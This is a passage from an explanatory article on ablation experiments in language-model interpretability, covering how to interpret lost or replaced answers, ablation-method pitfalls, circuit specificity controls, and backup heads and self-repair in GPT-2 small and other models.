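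Ablating other parts of the model weakens the skill itself. Some attention heads lower the scores of digits that already appear in a particular row, column or box. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average, the scores of illegal moves in each head's own region rose by 0.94 to 1.69 units, while those in a comparable region fell slightly. The damage pushes the model towards one predictable kind of error, but score changes of this size don't show that it made illegal moves.

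They also edited the residual stream on 300 boards so that the digit the model was about to place seemed to be in the row, column and box already. The model's first choice nearly always changed, and the new choice was legal in 60 to 76% of cases, depending on the layer. A switch to a legal move is weaker evidence of a surviving skill than a switch to another forced move, because a legal move only has to avoid repeating a digit, and many legal moves are wrong.

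### Removing an answer and producing another

Most questions have no second right answer for a language model to fall back on, so researchers often try to install an alternative. Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revision of the 2025 probe-prompting study discussed earlier. An attribution graph maps how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer on one prompt. Birardi and Paulo grouped the features in these graphs by concept, such as "Texas" or "about to say Austin". To change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", they multiplied the Texas features by −2, which is not a plain ablation, and the California features by 20.

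The earlier figures for questions about the United States and books come from a comparison across four domains. The random sets in that comparison had the same number of features in each layer as the chosen sets, but their features came from outside every concept group.

| What the prompt asks for | Pairs of answers | Old answer gone, chosen features | Old answer gone, random features | Intended answer appears, chosen features | Intended answer appears, random features |
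|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The most common result was that the old answer disappeared and the intended one did not appear, which happened in 63.3% of attempts on state capitals and 44.3% on founders. Birardi and Paulo report that this was the most common result in all four domains, but their figures for paintings contradict this, because the old answer survived in 62.2% of those attempts. For books, they report that the old answer disappeared and the intended one did not appear in 66.2% of attempts. That is more than the share in which the old answer disappeared at all, so the two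 figures must come from different counts.

The proposed explanation is that weakening any set with enough of the features behind an answer will remove it, but producing another answer requires strengthening features specific to that answer. Weakening a feature removes its support for "Austin" whatever the feature represents, and the probability that "Austin" loses spreads over the whole vocabulary. For "Sacramento" to become the top answer, the strengthened features have to encode Sacramento in particular and raise its probability above that of every other word.

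The results fit the argument about specificity well, since random features almost never produced the intended answer, but they fit the argument about coverage less well. The random sets came from outside the concept groups and weren't designed to cover the old answer's features, yet they removed the old answer more often than the chosen features did in three of the four domains. Any large enough disturbance seems to remove the old answer. Some of that disturbance probably comes from the amplification, because the control also multiplies some of its random features by 20.

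The two rates also don't show how the failures differ. In one attempt to change the answer from Vermont's capital to Kansas's, the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city that isn't the capital. In an attempt to replace the founder of the company behind Windows with the founder of Oculus, the model's top answer was "Rift", an Oculus product. Both answers are wrong but on topic, which suggests that the features encoded Kansas and Oculus but not the capital or the founder. An attempt to change the answer from Indiana's capital to Arkansas's produced the meaningless fragment "tonode", but with the multiplier reduced from 20 to 5, the model correctly answered "Little Rock". Birardi and Paulo chose their case studies because they were striking, so these examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

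The Arkansas case also shows that a failed attempt can reflect the intervention more than the model. Birardi and Paulo went on to try seven combinations of feature groups and a range of strengths for every pair, keeping the best result. The intended answer then appeared in 72.8% of attempts on capitals, 77.8% on authors, 41.7% on founders and 18.9% on painters. For books, the largest gain came from leaving out the features for the character named in the prompt. With those features included the rate was about 6%, and with only the book and author features it was 66.7%. Random features reached at most 7.6% in any domain after a similar search. (Their rate for capitals fell from 4.6% to 0.7% under a rule that keeps the best of several tries, which should only raise it, so the scoring probably changed between the two figures.)

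The model's weights did not change, and it could evidently name the right author throughout. Likewise, if a researcher removes a model's associational answer to a causal question and no causal answer appears, a better-targeted intervention may still reveal one.

### Errors in step-by-step arithmetic

A model that writes out its working leaves more evidence of what went wrong. In the preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple arithmetic word problems. They looked for heads whose activations, when copied from a step-by-step solution into a run that answers directly, made that run's output more like the step-by-step one. They found about 12 such heads per problem, then set them to zero at every token the model generated.

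The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32. One control set contains heads found by running the same search with random activations, which tends to find heads sensitive to any disturbance. The other contains heads picked at random.

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Word problem, direct answer | Word problem, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen with step-by-step activations | 3 | 4 | 0 |
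| Chosen with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Picked at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Dura and colleagues describe several failures behind a fall from 21 to 0 that looks like a complete loss of arithmetic. Some outputs lacked the closing statement, "The answer is", that the model was supposed to end with. Others mixed in material from the worked example at the start of the prompt, and in others the numbers were corrupted.

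If an ablated model stops before stating its final answer, it may still have done the arithmetic correctly, because the working may contain the right sum. The tester can read the working, or add the words "The answer is" to the unfinished solution and let the ablated model complete it.

An answer copied from the worked example usually doesn't show whether the model's ability is suppressed or absent. Suppose the example adds 5 and 3, and the new problem asks for 14 plus 312. An answer of 8 could be a copy of the example's result or a correct sum of the wrong numbers. An answer of 17 would be more informative because 17 appears nowhere in the prompt. The model would have mixed up the two problems but added 14 and 3 correctly. Changing the example's numbers would show how much the model takes from the example, if the wrong answers are checked for matching changes.

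Corrupted numbers are the most direct evidence about arithmetic, although the model might calculate correctly and then garble the digits as it writes them. The bare equations, such as "14 + 312 =", test arithmetic with no worked example to copy from and no need for a closing statement. Ablating the chosen heads cut the score on these from 11 to 3, while ablating randomly picked heads left it at 11. This indicates damage to how the model calculates or writes numbers. It doesn't show that the chosen heads are specific to reasoning in steps, because ablating the heads found with random activations also lowered the score, to 6. The equation test is a poor measure of what the model can do, since the intact model solved 21 word problems in steps but only 11 equations. With 32 problems, each of these figures could shift by several answers if the tests were repeated.

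The length of the answer probably also explains part of the fall. If an ablation spoiled one token in twenty at random, a one-token answer would be unaffected 95% of the time, but a 40-token solution would be unaffected only $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, of the time. Not every spoiled token ruins a solution, but even ablating randomly picked heads cut the step-by-step score from 21 to 12. Of the failures Dura and colleagues describe, only the corrupted numbers are evidence against the arithmetic capability, so we can't tell from a score of 0 out of 32 whether the ablated model still has it.

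### Building an error profile

Classifying errors by eye works for 32 problems but not for thousands of outputs. In the preprint *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities through brain damage. They use the symptom names only to describe text and state that the models don't have aphasia in the clinical sense.

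The study used five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The matrix was one of four in the attention mechanism or three in the MLP. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts that asked it to describe scenes, name objects, understand sentences or repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked whether each output showed each of 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, invented words, dropped grammatical words and repetition. This produced 112,426 scored outputs. The error profile of a lesion is the list of its 21 symptom rates.

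To compare attention with MLP damage, Roll and colleagues matched lesions in the same model and layer and at the same severity, then measured the distance between the profiles,

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - r'_k)^2},$$

where $r_k$ and $r'_k$ are the rates of symptom $k$ after the two kinds of damage. If one symptom differs by 3 percentage points, another by 4 and the rest not at all, the distance is 5 points.

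MLP and attention damage caused failures at nearly the same rate, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed by 3.73 points overall, or 8.05 points when the whole matrix was zero. MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning (by 2.72 points), stock phrases and drifting off topic. According to the paper's summary, attention damage mainly impairs fluency and word forms, but in its matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were 0.98 points more common after MLP damage.

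The symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Dropped grammatical words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and unclear meaning was most common after damage in the first half of the network. False starts and malformed words peaked when the damage was around 60% of the way through. One damaged Gemma model, asked to name a cutting tool, answered with the non-word "kneec". Damage beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no measurable effect. The depth map shows where each symptom peaks, not how common it is. The word-form errors, for example, appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average.

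These differences hold in the aggregate but are a weak guide to any single lesion. In a check on 480 Gemma outputs, the profiles for MLP damage and damage to one attention matrix differed by 17.3 points, but repeating the same lesion with different randomly chosen weights moved the profile by 13.5 points. A second scoring model agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of marks, but the two disagreed about the direction of some individual symptoms. The method also needs adapting for larger models, since damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms at seven billion parameters.

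A profile that scores each output separately can't distinguish constant output from redirected output. When asked to describe a scene of a boy pushing a girl, a Gemma model with one attention matrix removed kept repeating "The boy is pushing the girl." With an MLP matrix removed from the first layer instead, it wrote "the. the. the." Both outputs are repetitive, but only the first clearly depends on the prompt.

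The decoding method also affects whether a model's output loops. Roll and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and makes loops hard to leave. When they sampled tokens with some randomness and penalised repetition, the loops caused by removing one MLP matrix in Gemma disappeared. A constant output that disappears under sampling is weak evidence that the model can't produce anything else.

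### What each replacement supports

One ablation can produce several kinds of output, as in the arithmetic errors, so a tester should classify each replacement answer before drawing a conclusion about the model. The second row also covers the toy network that switched to its second rule.

| What replaces the lost answer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another right answer, such as the other forced move | The general skill works without the ablated part | Whether the model still holds the answer it no longer gives |
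| A wrong answer that follows a rule, such as adding numbers from the worked example | The model still reads its input and can do whatever the new rule requires | Whether abilities that the new rule doesn't need are intact |
| The same output for every question | The ablation stopped the answer from depending on the question | Whether the capability is absent, still suppressed or cut off from a broken output step |
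| Answers with no rule the tester can find | The ablation disrupted the computation behind the answer | Whether a weaker or better-aimed ablation would leave the capability working |
| No record beyond the loss of the old answer | The disturbance was large enough to dislodge that answer | Whether the ablated part had anything to do with the capability |

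## Damage caused by the ablation method

These interpretations assume that the ablation removed what the researcher meant to remove, and that the score fell because that part was gone. If either assumption is false, the way the researcher ran the test can alone make a capability look absent or a head look responsible for an answer.

Researchers had noted by 2023 that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices can change a result by rescoring the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. In the original study, the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections between components instead of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit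 specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and using values from other prompts instead of averages tended to lower it too. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

The order of averaging and dividing also changes the result. Suppose the intact model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 units on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone does so by 3 and 1. Averaging across prompts first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

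Juli Huang's October 2026 paper *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines three more basic problems, using GPT-2 small and its smaller relative DistilGPT2.

### Ablating the wrong quantity

Researchers ablate a head with a hook, a short piece of code that changes an activation while the model runs. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces its own output. The layer places these outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them before they reach the residual stream. While auditing existing code, Huang found a hook attached after this projection. It set a head-sized slice of the result to zero, but every head can contribute to every slice at that point.

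For example, suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 5, and the projection turns these into their sum, 8, and the first minus the second, −2. Ablating the first head means replacing the 3 with 0 before the projection, which gives 5 and −5. The misplaced hook instead replaces the sum with 0 after the projection, which gives 0 and −2. This removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves the rest of the first head's in place.

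Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both ways on a copying task, in which the model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

A misplaced hook can make a head look responsible for damage to its neighbours. It can also leave a suppressing head partly active, so that the right answer stays hidden and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model lacks the capability. Huang guards against both errors by testing, before the experiment, that the hook zeroes only the intended slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

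### Scores that cannot fall any further

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying items right and 0.0% of sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, so an ablation can't lower its addition score. A large loss in copying ability would lower the copying score, but the model can also become much less confident without changing its first choice, which leaves the score the same.

Huang therefore also measured log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, in units called nats. The average was −0.83 nats for copying, a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 nats for arithmetic, or about 1 in 1,700. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the copying figure by 0.412 nats on average. That would reduce a probability of 44% to 29%, and a word with that probability can easily still be the model's first choice.

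Floor effects in accuracy are most misleading when the task at the floor serves as a control. The average effect of the ablation on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than its effect on arithmetic, so arithmetic must have fallen by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as copying. A tester who recorded only accuracy would see arithmetic stay at 0.0% and might conclude that the ablation affected only copying.

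Log-probability doesn't fully solve this problem. On sums the model can't do, the probability of the right answer may mostly reflect how strongly the model expects a number of any kind. A fall of 0.27 nats is evidence of general disruption, but it is hardly evidence of damage to arithmetic skill, since GPT-2 small doesn't seem to have that skill. A better control task is one the model does well but not perfectly.

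### An effect that was real but not specific

Choosing the five most damaging heads to ablate out of 144 and measuring their effect on the same data will overstate that effect, because some of those heads ranked highly by luck. Huang chose the heads on 100 copying items and measured their effects on another 100. Luck mattered little, since the rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974.

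The average effect of 0.412 nats comes from the second half. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and sets of other heads from the same layers averaged 0.051. With $B$ random sets, of which $k$ do at least as well as the chosen heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412, so $p$ is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. These heads clearly matter for copying.

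It is less clear whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Their specificity score, the effect on copying minus the effect on arithmetic, was 0.139 nats, and the p-value of 0.078 means that about 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well. The one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 items per task, gave a specificity of 0.056 nats and a p-value of 0.274. On DistilGPT2, the specificity was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it. Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where they could be doing general processing of the input, which fits the result for that model.

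Each of these effects is an average over heads ablated one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five are ablated at once. Huang also used only zero ablation, which introduces a value that never occurred in training.

### What each replacement value removes

A head's output can be split into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

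where $\mu$ is the average output over some set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation on prompt $x$. As *Thinking Sparks!* sets out, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the head's output at all. Mean ablation tests whether it needs the variation from prompt to prompt.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that zeroing an attention head can have a very different effect from replacing its output with its average. The experiment appears in a single forum post about one layer, and its author warns that the effect sizes come from one run. The author trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into features, on layer 12. One feature responded to repeated words, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." Zeroing head 3 of that layer (L12H3) cut the feature's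 activation by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Before running the second test, the author had half-drafted a write-up naming this head as the feature's source.

Suppose the feature's average activation is 18 units, and the head supplies between 9 and 11 of them, 10 on average. Zero ablation lowers the average to 8, a fall of 56%. Mean ablation leaves it at 18, because the head still supplies 10 units on every prompt. If the contributions simply add up, mean ablation can't change the feature's average over those prompts, however important the head is. The 7% rise must come from parts of the computation where contributions don't simply add up.

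The mean-ablation result is weak evidence that the head doesn't drive the feature, because the prompts used to compute the average also all contained a repeated word. If the head signals that a word has appeared before, it does so on every one of those prompts, and the average preserves the signal. A better test would average over prompts with and without repetition, then check whether the feature still distinguishes the two kinds.

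The code printed in the post attaches the hook to the output of the whole attention module, as in the faulty method above, yet it selects a head as if the heads' outputs were still separate. The code may only be a sketch, but a replication should first check where the hook is attached.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the same point in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled directly into the weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection looks necessary, while resample ablation replaces it with the same information, so the connection looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, but for different definitions of the task. On the Mary-and-John sentences, zero ablation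 also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names.

The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters in a causal test. A head might carry the signal that a question is about an action rather than an observation. If the tester averages only over questions about actions, that signal is constant and survives the ablation. Averaging over both kinds of question removes it.

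| Ablation | What replaces the output | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The constant and the varying part | Later layers may receive values they never met in training |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | What varies within that set | Anything shared by the whole set survives |
| Resample | The output on another prompt | What differs between the two prompts | The borrowed value can point to a wrong answer |
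| Optimal | The constant that does least harm | What varies with the prompt | It can hide the model's need for a constant signal |

The last method comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, in which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson distinguish the loss of information about the prompt from spoofing, the harm done by the inserted value. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x;a),\, M(x))\big],$$

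where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. Zero contains no information about the prompt, and neither does $a^*$. If zero does more damage, the extra can't come from losing information about the prompt.

The ablation method usually causes most of the measured damage. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, replacing a component's output with the optimal constant did, for the median component, 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as using a resampled value. By this measure, about 89% of the typical zero-ablation effect came from the choice of zero. Some of that may be the loss of a constant signal that the model uses, so zero ablation is still a legitimate test, but it is a poor measure of how much information a component carries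 about the prompt.

### Circuits that damage every task alike

GPT-2 small was too weak at arithmetic to provide a good second task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested specificity in five stronger models: Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, finding an object's colour in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

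They searched for circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations to activation patching. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their specificity gap for a task is the accuracy it loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. Both losses are measured on the same task, so a task that is fragile under any ablation doesn't get a large gap for that reason alone.

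For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For circuits made of individual neurons, the average gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP.

Ablating the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size, by an average of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. This matched control shows only that the chosen components matter more than arbitrary ones, which is also true of components that every task needs.

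The make-up of these circuits explains much of the result. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth is about 24 components, including 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Setting nearly all of a model's MLP layers to zero would probably ruin performance on any task. The circuit also leaves too few MLP layers outside it to form a random set with the same mix of components, which weakens the matched control. RelP circuits contain fewer MLP layers. Their gaps were about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three, but ablating them did only slightly more damage than ablating random sets.

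Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For five tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits are specific but vary between examples. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred on at least half of the examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Such variation can hide an effect. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template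 and that the features that pick the name differ between examples.

Their results don't depend much on the replacement value. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses from zero-ablating heads and MLP layers correlated at 0.97 with those from mean-ablating them. The disagreement in the Gemma feature experiment therefore doesn't occur with every ablation, though measuring large drops in accuracy from ablating whole circuits is a much coarser test than measuring one head's effect on one feature.

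Ablation can also do more selective damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on school maths problems. The score on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. A separate arithmetic score fell by 60.2% and 55.4% respectively, while a score labelled "GEN", presumably for general ability, fell by 1.0% in both cases. Ablating five random heads lowered the maths score by about 6% and had no clear effect on arithmetic. Arithmetic was also the exception in the five smaller models, so it may be easier to separate from other skills than most capabilities are.

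A claim that an ablation removed one capability needs evidence about the model's other capabilities. If ablating a model's "causal reasoning" circuit makes the model fail interventional questions, but ablating its colour circuit does too, the first result doesn't show that the model lost causal reasoning in particular.

### The same recipe on three models

Researchers often choose attention heads by what they attend to, then ablate them to confirm their role. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this method on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Before ablation, all three models rank the right name above the wrong one in over 99% of the Mary-and-John sentences. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after mean ablation of each group of heads.

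| What the ablated heads attend to | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| The right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| The repeated, wrong name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A kind of head that is essential in one model may not help another, and may even hurt its performance. Xu tested 12 combinations of task and model, covering this task and three others, and found no two in which the same kind of head mattered most to a similar degree. Whether a head attends to the right name is also a poor guide to its role, since ablating the heads that do so slightly improved Pythia's performance. If a researcher ablated the counterpart of a known circuit in a second model and saw no change, they would learn little about whether that model has the capability.

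Some effects here also did not show up in accuracy. Ablating the heads in OLMoE that attend to the wrong name barely changed the model's accuracy but reduced its preference for the right name over the wrong one from 3.95 units to 0.95.

Ablating randomly chosen heads can also greatly reduce accuracy. On a task that asks for the next item in a sequence, such as the next month, ablating OLMo's five chosen heads, all in the first layer, lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so most of the damage did not depend on which first-layer heads were removed. An earlier comparison used only one random set, which lowered accuracy by 40.7 points and so understated the average damage. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, the results may understate how much more harmful it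 was to remove the chosen heads.

One ablation appears to have released a suppressed capability. In sentences that state where two people live and then ask about one of them, Pythia named the right city 49.0% of the time. Ablating five heads that Xu had expected to help raised this to 86.4%, and ablating any one of the five raised it by 13 to 23 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Part of the gain may come from Pythia answering with a city more often, because it already preferred the right city to the wrong one on 73% of prompts before the ablation. But that preference also grew by 1.04 units, which suggests that the heads had been interfering with the choice of city. This is the only clear case of such interference in the study.

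Xu used one trained copy of each model, so the differences could partly reflect chance in training. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small names the right person in 13% of the Mary-and-John sentences, while Mueller and colleagues found 92%. The gap is large enough that the prompts or the scoring need checking.

### Controls to look for

A reader can judge an ablation result by five controls, each of which needs some care in a causal reasoning test like the one with 100 scenarios.

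1. **A continuous score beside accuracy.** On yes/no questions, this can be the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers, averaged separately for agreement and conflict items.
2. **Two types of ablation.** Zero and mean ablation make a useful pair if the average covers both associational and interventional questions. If only zero ablation has an effect, the model may need nothing more than a constant signal from the component. If neither does, self-repair remains a possible reason.
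3. **Matched random components.** The sets should match the chosen one in size, type of component and layer. With 10 random sets, the p-value can't go below 1/11, or 0.09, even if the chosen heads beat them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.
4. **An unrelated task.** The intact model should do it well but not perfectly, and the answers should have the same format, such as yes/no questions about plain facts. Ablating that task's own circuit and retesting the causal questions also shows whether the first circuit was special.
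5. **Held-out items.** The tester should choose components on some scenarios and report results on others. Both versions of a scenario belong in the same half, because they share most of their words.

These controls can take little computation. Huang ran the whole GPT-2 small experiment in 199 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the 2,000 control sets required no further runs of the model because they reused the effects of the 144 single-head ablations. This reuse works only for averages of single-head effects. Testing a claim about several heads removed together requires a separate run for every random set, because heads can compensate for one another.

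## Backup heads and circuits without backups

In some circuits, ablating the heads that normally produce an answer barely changes the answer, because other heads take over. Other circuits need all their parts, and ablating a single head removes most of the capability. A tester has to find out whether a circuit has backups, because the same test result means different things in the two cases.

### The heads that supply "Mary"

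The best-documented backups belong to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the Mary-and-John task. The model has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name. Heads in earlier layers detect the repetition and pass that information to the last word. There, three heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and add a vector to the residual stream that raises its score. Eight more heads, called backup name movers, attend to the same name but normally add much less. All eight are in the last three layers.

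In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 preprint, Zhiren Gong and colleagues set the three name movers to zero. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, before and after this change.

| Source of the preference | Intact model | Name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
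| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had supplied 2.52 units, but the preference fell by only 0.28. The eight known backups replaced 1.11 of the lost units and the other 133 heads replaced 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation. The heads' contributions don't add up to the total because other components contribute too. Some of the 133 other heads normally lower the preference for the right name, and they probably lower it less once the name movers stop promoting it.

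Ablating only the eight backups also has little effect, lowering the score by 0.30 units. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 that their separate effects add up to. A tester who ablated one head at a time would conclude that none of the eleven mattered much. With all eleven ablated, the model still prefers the right name in 71% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

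### Self-repair that involves no backup

The researchers who first mapped this circuit found the backups by disabling the name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in factual recall, on prompts such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

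Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text, in models from about 120 million to 7 billion parameters. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside anything that later components do with that output. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

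If a head directly adds 0.5 units to a score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablation improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda also identified two causes of self-repair that involve no backup. One is the normalisation step before the model's output, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else in it is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. They roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The other cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 unit to the right word's score and later neurons respond by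 subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

The model has no second way of finding the answer in either case. Self-repair alone is therefore not evidence of a backup. To show that a backup exists, a researcher has to find components that contribute more to the answer once the usual ones are ablated.

### Why a backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues use a small artificial circuit to prove that tests on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once a researcher ablates them, and let $b$ be 1 or 0 in the same way for the backup. The support for the right answer is

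$$q + (1-q)\,b.$$

When $q$ is 1, the support is 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup or slightly adjusting its output changes nothing. The same would be true of a head unrelated to the task, so no score based on a head's effects in the intact model can distinguish this backup from an irrelevant head. When $q$ is 0, the support equals $b$ and depends entirely on the backup.

Real backup heads are slightly easier to detect. One in layer 10 gives 29% of its attention to the right name at the last word, although it adds only 0.07 units to the model's preference for that name. After the name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21. A researcher could suspect the head's role from its attention, but Xu's results on three other models show that attention poorly predicts what a head does.

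### Measuring how much a head's effect grows

The method that Gong and colleagues propose needs a primary set of heads that a researcher has already identified. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the new scores.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head as well and record the further change.
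4. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, then rank the heads by the result.

For a head $u$ and a primary set $S$, this growth is

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = E\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - E\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the list of scores from the intact model and each other $z$ is the list after ablating the heads in its subscript. The size of a change $v$ is

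$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. This is a variance that gives more weight to likely tokens. If an ablation raises every score by the same amount, $E$ is zero, which makes sense because the model's probabilities haven't changed.

Suppose only two next words are possible, and the intact model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%. If ablating a head lowers the score of "Mary" by $c$ and doesn't change the score of "John", then $E = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times c^2 = 0.16c^2$. Four imaginary heads would have the following results.

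| Head | Fall in the score of "Mary", primary heads working | Fall, primary heads ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.158 |
| Head that always helps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that can only work with the primary heads | 1.0 | 0 | −0.160 |

Ranking heads by how much their effect grows when the primary heads are ablated puts the backup first, while ranking them by effect in the intact model would put it near the bottom, next to the irrelevant head. Subtracting the intact-model effect matters because the head that always helps has as large an effect as the backup once the primary heads are ablated.

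Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 141 remaining heads would take 9,870 joint ablations. This method takes 283 ablation runs over the set of prompts, or about six seconds on one GPU. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes about six minutes.

### How well the ranking finds the backups

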